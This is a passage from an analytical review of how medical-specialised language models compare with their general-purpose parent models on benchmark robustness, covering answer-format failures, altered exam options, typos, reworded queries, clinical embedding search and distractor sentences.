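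Earlier comparisons had also tended to ignore the possibility that differences in accuracy were due to chance. Without worked examples, the average win rate was 9.4% under the strict procedure. It rose to 70.5% when Jeong and colleagues used the medical model's prompt for both models and counted any difference in accuracy as a win. The higher figure reflects both mistakes, so the increase cannot be attributed to the shared prompt alone.

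The prompt experiment is a small robustness test. Llama 2 scored lower on the same questions when the layout and worked examples changed. Clinical Camel might be just as sensitive to such changes. Testing both models with the prompt that suited Llama 2 would show which handles an unfamiliar layout better.

### Clinical notes and the form of the answer

If medical training helps with messy text, the benefit should be clearer on clinical notes than on tidy exam questions. The extended study therefore added tests based on notes. It also added three medical models, for a total of ten. Three of the note-based tests were run with three worked examples. In one, the model decides whether a statement follows from a sentence in a note. In the other two, CASI and MIMIC-III, it works out what an abbreviation stands for. Across these three tests, the medical models won eight of the 30 comparisons with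 the general models they came from, tied five and lost 17.

Domain priors mostly didn't help in the abbreviation tests, even though these tests are close to the earlier example of "MS" in a cardiology note, where such a prior should help. When Jeong and colleagues weighted each abbreviation equally, so that the common ones did not dominate, none of the ten medical models was more accurate than its parent on CASI, and three were on MIMIC-III. Nearly all of these models had learned their medicine mainly from published articles, where abbreviations are usually spelled out, so their priors may not have suited clinical notes. The notes also have no clean version for comparison, so the results can't show how much accuracy the models lost because of the abbreviations.

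A change in the scoring method showed that many of the losses had little to do with medicine. In the standard method, the model writes freely and a program looks for exactly one matching option. In the alternative, called constrained decoding, the model can produce only an option letter, and the most probable letter counts as its answer. The table also includes results after task fine-tuning, in which both models in a pair were trained on examples of the task before the test.

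| Questions | Setting | Comparisons | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | Three examples, free answer | 89 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Exams | Three examples, letters only | 89 | 11.2% | 74.2% | 14.6% |
| Exams | After task fine-tuning | 26 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples, free answer | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples, letters only | 30 | 33.3% | 23.3% | 43.3% |
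| Clinical notes | After task fine-tuning | 75 | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

On exam questions, restricting the output to answer letters removed more than half of the medical models' losses and hardly changed their number of wins. The medical models had often failed to give an answer that the program could recognise. The clearest example is BioMedGPT 7B, which lost all eight comparisons on clinical notes when given no worked examples, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. When restricted to letters, it won four of the eight and lost three. Its developers had published few details about how to prompt it, which may have worsened its results.

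Task fine-tuning removes most of this problem because it teaches both models what an answer should look like. After fine-tuning, the medical models won just over half of the comparisons on exam questions and lost none. The average gain was 1.6 points, so medical training had added some usable knowledge, but not much. On clinical notes, 68 of the 75 comparisons between fine-tuned models were ties, and any advantage in reading untidy hospital prose was too small to detect.

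Domingo-Aldama and colleagues measured the format problem directly by checking how often models followed a rule to answer with a single letter. Llama 3 8B complied 85.9% of the time. All the medical models built on Llama 3 did much worse, and some never complied. BioMistral and its parent model both rarely complied, so BioMistral's failures can't be blamed on medical training. Llama 3.1 and its medical descendants almost always answered with only a letter.

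This kind of failure can look like a lack of medical knowledge. In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024), three older medical models produced nothing comprehensible until the researchers moved the patient's case to the end of the prompt. Even then, one of them, PMC-Llama 7B, got only 2.3% of the multiple-choice cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right. Random guessing would score far higher, so the low score must mostly reflect unusable answers.

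### Choosing the right parent

Dorfner and colleagues chose test material that was unlikely to be in the medical models' training data: 347 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 140 from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and several tasks based on patient records. On the *New England Journal* cases, OpenBioLLM 8B scored 30.0% and Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 64.3%. The larger models scored almost the same, with 74.1% for OpenBioLLM 70B and 74.6% for Llama 3 70B Instruct.

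The 34-point gap between the small models is weaker evidence that medical training does harm than it looks, because it also reflects Meta's instruction tuning of Llama. According to Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM 8B came from the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had no instruction tuning. Compared with that base version, on different questions, OpenBioLLM 8B tied on 61.5% of the exam sets and lost on 30.8%. BioMistral has a similar problem, because the researchers compared it with a later release of Mistral than the one it came from. OpenBioLLM 70B did come from the instruction-tuned Llama, so the near-tie between the large models is the more trustworthy result.

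That pair was also tested on LongHealth, a set of questions about 20 long, fictional patient records. One task supplies the relevant record, and another adds unrelated documents as distractors. With the distractors, Llama 3 70B fell from 81.65% to 77.90%, and OpenBioLLM 70B from 80.20% to 75.60%. OpenBioLLM's drop was 0.85 points larger, which is negligible, particularly since the models' answers involved random sampling. JSL-MedMNX 7B, a medical model built on Mistral, lost 12.95 points, about eight more than Mistral's 4.8.

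Another LongHealth task tests whether a model recognises that the record does not contain the answer. The large medical model scored 62.9% to Llama's 91.7%, although the two were nearly equal when the record contained the answer. JSL-MedMNX scored 52.25% to Mistral's 42.45%. Since one medical model did worse than its parent and the other did better, neither result can be generalised to medical training as a whole.

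### Newer pairs

MedGemma is a better-documented case. It shares a post-training recipe with Gemma 3, so the two are more like parallel models than an original and its derivative. They suit the comparison well because MedGemma kept the general training that many older medical models lacked.

*MedGemma Technical Report* gives the developer's own figures. The four-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 64.4% on MedQA and Gemma 3 scored 50.7%, a much larger gap than any average gain in the older studies. On MedXpertQA, a harder exam that Google kept out of the training data, the gap was 2.6 points (14.2% against 11.6%). Low scores leave less room for a gap, but training on similar questions may also have inflated the MedQA result. On MMLU Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, MedGemma scored 39.1% and Gemma 3 scored 43.6%.

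The 27-billion-parameter models are harder to compare. MedGemma scored 87.7% on MedQA and Gemma scored 74.9%, but MedGemma's score used test-time scaling, meaning extra computation for each answer. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* lists the same-sized MedGemma at 85.3%, so most of the lead probably does not depend on the extra computation. A medical model does not necessarily do better on medical questions than a general-purpose one. In the same report, the newer four-billion-parameter MedGemma 1.5 scored 69.1% on MedQA, while Qwen3 VL 4B, an unrelated general-purpose model of about the same size, scored 76.8%.

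One of Google's tests, AgentClinic, had incomplete input by design. The model plays a doctor who must question a simulated patient and order tests before making a diagnosis. MedGemma 27B correctly diagnosed 56.2% of the cases adapted from MedQA, compared with 50.7% for Gemma. On cases adapted from hospital records, the scores were 46.0% and 35.2%. With about 200 cases in each set, only the second difference is too large to attribute easily to chance. These are still among the more encouraging results for medical training, because the model had to find the missing facts itself.

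None of these tests compares clean and damaged versions of the same question. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) varied the prompts given to MedGemma but did not test Gemma alongside it, so their results can't show how much more MedGemma's performance drops than Gemma's.

### Altered exam questions

Domingo-Aldama and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and medical models built from it, Aloe-Beta and their own Marmoka models, on both original and altered questions. To make Marmoka-en, they trained four copies of Llama with different settings, each on 6.5 billion words of English medical text, almost all of it from PubMed, and merged the copies. They also trained a version on 410,000 medical instructions and merged it with Marmoka-en to make Marmoka-en+it.

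The team excluded models that could not reliably answer with a single letter. This keeps format errors from dominating the results, but it also removes the models that medical training seems to have damaged most.

Four of the alterations change only the answer options. The researchers shuffled the options, gave them random letters, replaced the correct one with "None of the others", or added that phrase as an extra option that is always wrong. The last three also involve shuffling. Every model answered each set of questions in three runs with three different prompts. The table gives accuracy on MedQA, with the medical models' scores calculated from their published differences from Llama.

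| MedQA version | Llama 3.1 8B | Aloe-Beta | Marmoka-en | Marmoka-en+it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.42% | 59.64% | 61.34% | 62.41% |
| Shuffled | 61.77% | 60.97% | 61.74% | 63.22% |
| Random labels | 58.80% | 58.85% | 59.66% | 61.25% |
| "None of the others" added | 56.10% | 59.05% | 59.18% | 60.54% |
| Correct option replaced | 27.47% | 10.45% | 18.43% | 15.87% |

Medical training had almost no effect on the models' robustness to shuffling and relabelling. Across the three medical models and all four English question sets, the excess drop from these changes ranged from −1.1 to +1.5 points.

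Replacing the correct option had a far larger effect. Llama's accuracy fell by 32.95 points, from 60.42 to 27.47, and Aloe-Beta's fell by 49.19, from 59.64 to 10.45. Aloe-Beta's excess drop was therefore 16.2 points, three times the cautious margin of error for a test of MedQA's size. The excess drop was 10.0 points for Marmoka-en and 13.6 for Marmoka-en+it. Aloe-Beta's excess drops on the other English question sets were similar, between 14.7 and 18.5 points.

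This result alone would suggest that medical training had replaced understanding with a habit of matching questions to familiar answers. In the other test with the same phrase, however, the medical models were more robust. When the researchers only added "None of the others", Llama lost 4.3 points on MedQA and Aloe-Beta lost 0.6. The excess drop was −3.7 points for Aloe-Beta, −2.2 for Marmoka-en and −2.5 for Marmoka-en+it.

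### What "None of the others" measures

Domingo-Aldama and colleagues suggest that Llama may just be more likely to choose "None of the others", which would lower its score when that option is always wrong and raise it when the option is always right.

The MedQA scores fit this well. Compared with the shuffled version, adding the phrase lowered Llama's score by 5.7 points, the two Marmoka models' by 2.6 and 2.7, and Aloe-Beta's by 1.9. When the phrase was correct, Llama chose it 27% of the time, the Marmoka models 18% and 16%, and Aloe-Beta 10%. Llama therefore had both the largest drop and the highest rate of choosing the phrase correctly, while Aloe-Beta had the lowest of each. If Llama were just better at noticing that every other option was wrong, adding the phrase should not have lowered its score more than the other models' scores.

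The test is weak because a program that always chose "None of the others", without reading the question, would score 100% when the phrase replaced the correct option. It would score 0% when the phrase was only an addition. Averaging the two tests would not reveal the problem, because the program's average of 50% would beat all four models, the best of which, Llama, averages about 42%.

A fairer measure would be

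share choosing the phrase when it is right − share choosing it when it is wrong.

The difference would be zero for a model that chose the phrase equally often in both cases. The replacement test gives the first share. The drop in accuracy from adding the phrase does not give the second, because a model may choose the phrase on a question it would have got wrong anyway. Counting how often each model chooses the added phrase would show how much of Llama's advantage comes from a tendency to choose it and how much from an ability to reject bad options.

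The 16-point excess is therefore poor evidence about medical knowledge. Llama and Aloe-Beta were less than a point apart on the original questions, and removing the right answer doesn't remove a model's knowledge of the disease. The test does provide evidence about behaviour, because Aloe-Beta picked a wrong option almost 90% of the time, while blind guessing among four options would have been wrong only 75% of the time. Its training included worked solutions to questions from MedQA and similar exams, in which one of the options is always right. It may have learned to pick the best match even when nothing on the list is right. That tendency would be a concern if a clinician offered a model three possible diagnoses that were all wrong.

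PubMedQA's questions are about research findings and come with the abstract of the relevant article. After the replacement, Llama still scored 64.1% on them, and Marmoka-en+it scored 65.6%, slightly more than its parent. Models can probably reject a wrong answer more easily when the evidence is in the prompt than when they rely on memory.

### When the model rewrites its own input

In the study's other tests, the model answers with the help of its own reasoning or from its own summary or paraphrase. The researchers also read 21 intermediate texts for each model and each kind of rewriting to see what had gone wrong.

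Having the models reason before answering made little difference to the comparison. On MedQA, it raised Llama's score by 3.0 points to 63.4%, and all three medical models scored within about a point of that. Llama gained more from reasoning than the Marmoka models did, so reasoning might reduce the value of extra training, but the effect is small.

Aloe-Beta had a more serious weakness when answering from summaries. On the medical part of MMLU, it scored a point higher than Llama on the original questions, but when each model worked from its own summaries, Aloe-Beta scored 23.5% and Llama 68.7%. Guessing would be expected to score 25%. Aloe-Beta's summaries often left out the answer options, although the prompt said to keep them, so it often had nothing to choose from. On the other three English question sets, it stayed within two points of Llama, so a general loss of medical knowledge or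 of the ability to summarise probably doesn't explain the failure.

For a user, though, the result is as bad as if the model lacked the knowledge. The specialised model had kept its knowledge, but in software that condenses a long record before asking a question about it, the model could still write a poor summary and then have to answer from it.

The results for paraphrasing were mixed. On MedQA, the human review found that Aloe-Beta had removed clinical details or altered facts such as the patient's demographics, sometimes enough to change the right answer. The researchers suspect that this comes from its training data, where many of the worked solutions to MedQA and MMLU questions began by condensing the case. Yet its MedQA score after paraphrasing was only a point below Llama's, much the same gap as before. On PubMedQA, Llama fell from 81.4% to 61.3% and Aloe-Beta only from 81.5% to 71.4%,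 an excess drop of −10 points. The human review covered only a handful of texts per question set, which is enough to identify a kind of error but not to estimate how often it occurs or to explain the PubMedQA result.

### The Spanish results

The clearest gains from extra training came in Spanish. The team trained three copies of Llama on about 900 million words of Spanish medical text, most of it collected from the web, and 310,000 general instructions in Spanish. They merged the copies to make Marmoka-es, and merged that with the model trained on medical instructions to make Marmoka-es+it. The table gives their results on the Spanish version of CareQA, a set of about 5,600 questions from Spain's exams for specialist healthcare training.

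| Spanish CareQA version | Llama 3.1 8B | Aloe-Beta | Marmoka-es | Marmoka-es+it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.58% | 59.13% | 60.87% | 63.28% |
| Shuffled | 57.98% | 58.87% | 60.84% | 62.84% |
| Random labels | 54.67% | 56.28% | 56.61% | 58.95% |
| "None of the others" added | 50.30% | 55.55% | 54.14% | 56.98% |
| Correct option replaced | 30.99% | 12.78% | 25.35% | 25.48% |
| Model's own summary | 53.07% | 25.07% | 45.51% | 47.60% |
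| Model's own paraphrase | 49.19% | 44.71% | 49.67% | 53.77% |

On CareQA, Marmoka-es+it led Llama by 4.7 points on the original questions, a clear difference on a test of this size, and by 4.3 to 4.9 points after shuffling, relabelling and paraphrasing. The Marmoka models scored higher than Llama but lost about as many points when the questions were altered, although Domingo-Aldama and colleagues describe them as more robust to shuffling and relabelling. Marmoka-es+it lost 0.2 points less than Llama after shuffling and 0.4 points more after relabelling. A second Spanish set, Casimedicos, gave somewhat more favourable figures, but it has only 125 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of almost nine points either way.

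Summarising moved Marmoka-es+it from ahead of Llama on CareQA to 5.5 points behind, as its score fell about ten points more than Llama's. The reviewers again found that summarising had often deleted the answer options. Aloe-Beta fell to 25.07%, about what guessing would give. The "None of the others" condition produced the same opposite results as in English.

The effects of medical and Spanish training cannot be separated here, because the Marmoka-es models received both at once. Some results suggest that much of the gain came from the Spanish training. Llama scored 65.9% on the English version of CareQA, 7.4 points more than on the Spanish version, so it evidently had medical knowledge that it could not use as well in Spanish. Marmoka-es+it recovered 4.7 of those 7.4 points in Spanish. Aloe-Beta, which had medical training but no specific training in Spanish, gained only half a point on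 Spanish CareQA.

A copy of Llama trained on ordinary Spanish text would help show whether the benefit comes from the Spanish or the medical content of Marmoka-es's training. If the copy did as well as Marmoka-es, the benefit would come from the language. A hospital in Spain might still reasonably prefer Marmoka-es without knowing the source of the benefit.

### Typing errors and other fields

The Marmoka study covers only one eight-billion-parameter model and a few models derived from it, none of which uses extended reasoning, on short multiple-choice questions. Its changes to the answer options leave the patient's history as the examiners wrote it. A model could handle altered options well but do badly with a misspelled drug name or a sentence missing half its words, or the reverse.

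There is little direct evidence on how ordinary typing errors affect medical models compared with the general models they came from. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) compared general-purpose models, including Llama 3, with medical ones, including BioLlama3, after replacing medical terms with synonyms or rearranging sentences. Both kinds mostly tolerated a changed word but often failed after a change in sentence structure. This is weak evidence because a program chose the synonyms by numerical similarity, and its choices can change the question. One example replaces "auscultation" (listening to the chest) with "stethoscope", and a model that changes its answer after such a swap may be responding correctly.

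*Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) added random character errors to questions about medical images. The medical model Lingshu 7B was more robust than other open models on questions with fixed answers, but it had been trained on SLAKE, a set of radiology questions, which may explain the advantage. Larger studies of typing errors tend to omit specialised models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), for instance, covers 18 open models from the general-purpose Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families.

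Outside medicine, the coding experiments of Liu and colleagues come closest to this comparison, but their starting models already specialised in code, so the experiments compared two stages of specialisation. In law, Thede and colleagues measured answers to reworded questions before and after training, again testing wording rather than spelling. Neither study covers finance.

MedGemma and Gemma 3 would be good subjects for the missing medical experiment. Google has released both openly, and both are instruction-tuned, so format failures should be less of a problem than with the older pairs. A researcher could give both models the same questions with the same typing errors and compute the excess drop. With MedQA alone, the researcher could detect only a fairly large effect, perhaps four or five points. Adding MedMCQA's 4,183 questions would make it possible to detect smaller effects.

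## Comparisons between unrelated models under noise and distraction

Researchers have rarely tested matched pairs of models on typing errors, but they have often tested unrelated models on the same damaged text. These comparisons cover more models and more kinds of noise, though they can't separate the effect of medical training from the models' other differences. Even judging whether a medical model's drop in performance is large requires knowing how much the performance of general-purpose models drops.

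### What noise costs general-purpose models

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading commercial models of 2025, alongside six open models. The questions came from six multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, science, maths and logic. In one condition, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, a far higher rate than in ordinary typing. In another, GPT-4o rewrote the questions to change their sentence structure.

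| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, typos | Drop from typos | Drop from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 64.7% | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 57.6% | 7.1 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 9.3 | −1.8 |

Model size seems to protect more against typos when accuracy is measured above the level of guessing. If blind guessing scores about 25%, Llama 3.1 8B lost half of its accuracy above that level, and the 70B version lost less than a fifth. The raw drops alone make the benefit of size look small.

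Rewording lowered most models' scores by less than a point, and both Llama models improved. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by rewording them in more standard language. GPT-5 was the exception, but it ran with its internal reasoning set to a minimum, which probably lowered its scores. Reasoning in writing helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly. In an analysis that excluded responses without a readable answer, it reduced the average drop across three kinds of word-level damage from 2.8 points to 2.4.

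Noise can also change which model comes first. Qwen3 32B led Claude by 2.9 points on clean questions but trailed it by 0.4 with typos. Among the six open models, a single kind of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. The order of models with similar scores is often uncertain even without noise. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) compared 41 small open models on tasks such as recognising that "Set an alarm for 7am" is a request for an alarm. On one set of 500 voice-assistant requests, none of the differences among the top five models was statistically significant. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost the least to typos, but the researchers used only one random set of typos, so another set might have favoured a different model.

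Some very large drops have little to do with understanding the text. Romanou and colleagues' headline loss of about 21 points came from putting five quotation marks before and after the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. With worked examples in the prompt, the same change lowered the model's score from 33.1% to 10.7%, well below chance, probably because it failed to give its answer in the required form. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, Qwen3 32B fell from 37.2% to 0.9% after word-level damage because it copied the damage into its code. It wrote "numbe r" instead of "number", and the code would not run.

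*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested 12 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, putting typos into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. On MMLU, accuracy fell steadily as the errors increased, and Phi-3.5-mini had the largest loss, 10.6%. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, there was no clear trend, which Kodavali and Singh attribute to the difficulty of the questions. A simpler explanation is that small models answer many of these questions by guessing, so typos can't lower their accuracy much.

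Their explanation for Phi's loss, that clean training text makes a model fragile, is relevant to specialised models, but the evidence for it is mixed. Microsoft trained the Phi models largely on synthetic text and filtered web pages, which contain few typos, so the result seems to support the explanation. But in a smaller test by Romanou and colleagues, the newer Phi-4-mini lost 6.0 points under word-level damage, less than any of the three Qwen models and only slightly more than Llama 3.1 8B. Testing the explanation would require comparing models that differ only in their training text.

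### Clinical search models and reworded diagnoses

A well-known result against specialised models comes from search, not from question answering. Excoffier, Roehr and colleagues (2024), in *Generalist Embedding Models Are Better at Short-Context Clinical Semantic Search Than Specialized Embedding Models*, compared 19 embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers that is meant to represent its meaning. The lists in this study had between 384 and 1,024 numbers. A search program embeds the query and every document, then returns the document whose list is closest to the query's. The researchers used the ordinary straight-line distance:

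distance = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

where a and b are the two lists.

The documents were the descriptions in ICD-10-CM, the system of diagnosis codes that US hospitals use for billing. Excoffier and colleagues picked 100 codes at random, half of them broad categories and half detailed diagnoses. GPT-3.5 then reworded each description ten times, giving 1,000 queries. For example, "Traumatic amputation of shoulder and upper arm" became "Shoulder and upper arm amputated due to trauma". A model succeeded on a query if the nearest description in the code list was the original one.

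This design measures robustness to rewording quite directly. The unchanged description would be at distance zero from itself, so a model should score 100% on clean inputs, and every failure counts towards its accuracy drop.

The best general model, jina-embeddings-v2-base-en, found the right code for 84.0% of the rewordings, compared with 64.4% for the best clinical model, ClinicalBERT. The gap shrank from about 20 points to 10 when any code in the right broad category counted as correct, so some of ClinicalBERT's wrong codes were at least in the right category. For "Heart deterioration", the three best general models all found the code for heart failure, while the three best medical models returned three different wrong codes. All three general models were right and all three medical models wrong on 87 rewordings, and the reverse happened on only two.

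Excoffier and colleagues concluded that clinical models are more sensitive to small changes in wording, perhaps because their training text was too limited and narrow. However, the best general models had also been trained in a way that the clinical ones had not.

BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, learns by filling in missing words. That task doesn't require the model to represent sentences with the same meaning as similar lists of numbers. Sentence-matching training adds this requirement by using pairs of related texts and adjusting the model so that their lists move closer together, while those of unrelated texts move apart. This training closely resembled the test, in which models had to match a rewording to its original.

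Grouping the published scores by type of training changes the picture.

| Type of model | Number of models | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, with sentence-matching training | 5 | 79.7% | 74.6–84.0% |
| Medical, then general sentence-matching training | 1 | 78.1% | |
| General, without sentence-matching training | 4 | 42.1% | 31.5–52.1% |
| Medical, without sentence-matching training | 9 | 48.9% | 38.2–64.4% |

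Among models without sentence-matching training, the medical ones scored slightly higher on average than the general ones. Closely matched pairs differed by only about two points, in either direction. BERT scored 52.1% and BioBERT, its biomedical counterpart, 50.5%. Of two models designed for long documents, Longformer scored 48.6% and its clinical version 46.9%, while BigBird scored 36.0% and its clinical version 38.2%. Differences this small mean little in a test based on only 100 codes.

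The most useful comparison is between PubMedBERT and S-PubMedBERT, the only medical model with sentence-matching training. PubMedBERT, trained on medical articles, scored 48.9%. S-PubMedBERT, the same model after further training on the large general-purpose dataset MS MARCO, scored 78.1%. This 29-point gain is larger than the gap between the best general model and the best clinical one. Excoffier and colleagues counted S-PubMedBERT as a general model, so its score is not included in the clinical group.

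The researchers recognised that sentence-matching training was important and noted that measuring its effect properly would require a fully clinical model trained this way. They still saw an advantage for general training because jina-embeddings scored six points more than S-PubMedBERT. But S-PubMedBERT beat two of the five fully general models that had sentence-matching training. Because the models had different developers, data and training methods, the six-point gap can't be attributed to the medical text. A fairer experiment would compare BERT and BioBERT after giving both the same sentence-matching training.

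A hospital choosing a search model from these 19 would still have been right to pick jina-embeddings, but the result does not establish that training on medical text makes a search model fragile.

### Irrelevant sentences in neurosurgery questions

A domain prior could hurt performance when a medical term appears in a non-medical sense. In *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models on the self-assessment for neurological surgeons*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added distractors of this kind to 2,904 practice questions for the US neurosurgery board exam. For each question, they took a medical term from a wrong answer option and had GPT-4o write a sentence using it in a non-medical sense. If a wrong option mentioned cancer, the added sentence might be "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer."

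A reader who understands the distracting sentence can ignore it, but a model that responds only to the word "cancer" is more likely to choose a wrong option. Medical training might make this worse by strengthening the association between "cancer" and the disease. It might also help, because a model that has learned the right answer well is less likely to choose another.

All 28 models tested lost accuracy. The 19 open general-purpose models lost 5.6% to 20.4%, and the six proprietary models lost 1.4% to 6.7%. Six models passed the exam on clean questions, and one of those failed it when the distractors were added.

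The paper tested only three medical models, all open. Their average performance loss was between those of the general open models and the proprietary models, and did not differ significantly from either. The abstract nevertheless says that both medical and general open models declined more than proprietary ones. The statistical test supports this only for the general open models. With three medical models, it could have detected only a very large difference.

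General ability might explain most of the pattern. Across all 28 models, those with higher clean scores tended to lose fewer points (rank correlation of −0.66). The proprietary models had the highest clean scores and the smallest losses. If the medical models also knew more neurosurgery than the average open model, that alone might explain their smaller losses, even if their training had not taught them to ignore irrelevant text.

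Medical training may have helped in one subject. Performance fell significantly more on questions about neuropathology, the study of diseased nerve tissue, than on questions in several other subjects, but only among the general open models. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the field's terms have more than one meaning. Medical models might be better at separating those meanings, but only three were tested. The team also cites its earlier experiments, in which irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy by up to 18% and fine-tuning did not solve the problem.

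Dorfner and colleagues' comparison of OpenBioLLM 70B with Llama 3 70B therefore remains better evidence on distractors, although it covers only one pair of models. Unrelated documents reduced the two models' performance by almost the same amount.

### Reworded prompts across different architectures

Alkaeed's study of synonyms and rearranged sentences has one apparent advantage over the neurosurgery study, because it includes both Llama 3 and a medical relative, BioLlama3. It also includes GPT-3.5, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT. Its 100 questions come from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions.

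The main results are two measures of how closely a model's response resembles the reference answer, rather than accuracies. BERTScore compares the two texts word by word using embeddings, and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) compares the full texts. The table shows the effect of changing the sentence structure.

| Model | BERTScore, original | BERTScore, changed | USE, original | USE, changed |
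|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 91.9 | 89.6 |
| Llama 3 | 94.2 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 90.2 |
| BioLlama3 | 95.9 | 90.5 | 93.2 | 85.2 |
| ClinicalBERT | 91.2 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| BioBERT | 89.1 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 79.1 |

Alkaeed describes BioLlama3 as the most robust of the five models, but this conclusion depends on treating a high score as if it were a small drop. BioLlama3 has the highest BERTScore in every condition, and it also started highest. When the sentence structure changed, BioLlama3 lost 5.4 points on BERTScore and Llama 3 lost 4.3. On USE, BioLlama3 lost 8.0 points and Llama 3 only 2.8, so BioLlama3 went from just ahead of Llama 3 to five points behind. When medical terms were replaced, BioLlama3 lost 1.2 points less than Llama 3 on BERTScore but 1.0 more on USE.

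Even the drops are hard to interpret. Alkaeed acknowledges that text-similarity measures can miss a negation that reverses the clinical meaning. For example, "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient does not have pneumonia" are very similar as text. Alkaeed also states in the conclusion that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% for GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, but the closest figures in the results are response rates, defined as the share of valid responses. These can hardly be the share of correct answers, because BioBERT would then have answered 98% of difficult medical questions correctly without any training on the task.

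BioBERT and ClinicalBERT are encoders, which produce lists of numbers or fill in missing words. They don't write answers as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 do, and they normally need extra training before they can choose between options. Alkaeed used every model without fine-tuning and does not explain how the encoders produced their responses. The encoders' low scores could reflect the method used to turn their output into answers.

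Comparing models with very different architectures might show that one complete system gives steadier output than another, provided that each is suited to the task, but it can't show what medical training contributed. BioLlama3 and Llama 3 come closer to a useful comparison, but 100 questions and two conflicting similarity scores are not enough to establish which model is more robust to rewording.

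### False claims and everyday language

Patients often use less precise terms than doctors, and some repeat false claims they have read. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested both problems on four small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 nano. The study shows how widely general-purpose models can vary, but it has no direct evidence on specialised models because all four are general-purpose.

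The researchers used 100 questions from PubMedQA, 100 from MedQA and 100 tweets, which the models had to classify as for, against or neutral towards COVID-19 vaccines. In one condition, they added a false health claim to the prompt, with a warning that the evidence did not support it. In the other, they replaced medical terms with everyday equivalents from a dictionary of consumer health vocabulary.

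| Model | Accuracy, clean | Drop from a false claim | Drop from everyday wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 12.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.0% | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.0% | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 63.4% | 7.2 | 1.4 |

False claims lowered scores most in the tweet task, where Qwen2.5 7B lost 19 points. In one case, a tweet favourable to vaccines was paired with the claim that natural immunity is always better than immunity from a vaccine. All four models classified the tweet correctly without the claim and incorrectly with it. They may have treated the claim as true, or they may have treated it as part of the tweet. Separating the claim from the tweet more clearly would help only if the second explanation is right.

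Everyday wording had a small effect on average, but it sometimes mattered. For example, in a question about a patient with a blood clot, replacing the names of blood tests led two models to change a correct answer. The test was also easier than a real conversation, because a dictionary substitution keeps every symptom and measurement, while a patient might leave some out. Everyday wording could affect a model trained mainly on professional medical text more than it affected these four, but Zhao and Yang's results cannot show whether it would.

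Each model answered only 300 questions, so each accuracy has a margin of error of five or six points. Zhao and Yang's table shows that the confidence intervals for clean prompts and prompts with false claims overlap for every model except Mistral, although they say the intervals do not overlap. A paired test might still have found a real effect for the models with overlapping intervals.

The four models vary enough that comparing a medical model with a single unrelated general-purpose one could be misleading. A medical model that lost seven points to false claims would seem fragile next to Llama 3.1 8B and robust next to Mistral 7B, so the choice of comparison model could determine the result regardless of the effect of medical training.

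### What a buyer can learn

A hospital choosing a model wants the most reliable answers to the text its staff will enter, and cares less than a researcher studying specialisation about why one model does better. A test of unrelated models suits the hospital because it can include every realistic option. In the neurosurgery test, the proprietary models scored higher than the open ones with and without distractors, so a buyer could reasonably have favoured them.

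A model's accuracy on degraded input matters more to a buyer than how far that accuracy falls from its level on clean input. Typos reduced GPT-5's accuracy more than Llama 3.1 70B's, but GPT-5 still scored seven points higher on the input with typos.

Comparing a matched pair, a specialised model and its parent, isn't enough to decide which model to buy. Medical training might reduce a model's losses from typos by three points, yet both it and its parent could still be far worse than a third product. The comparison can help a developer decide whether to pay for more training of the same kind. It can also show a buyer that the specialised version has lost an ability its parent had, such as keeping the answer options when summarising a question.

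Commercial clinical assistants such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are difficult to compare with their underlying models, because outsiders can do so only if the vendor names the model and makes it available with the same settings. A product that searches medical sources before answering can also fail at the search step. A reworded question might lead the search to the wrong document, as it did with the diagnosis codes, and a good language model could then give a poor answer from irrelevant text. An overall score is useful to a buyer because it includes such failures, but it does not show which part of the product caused them.

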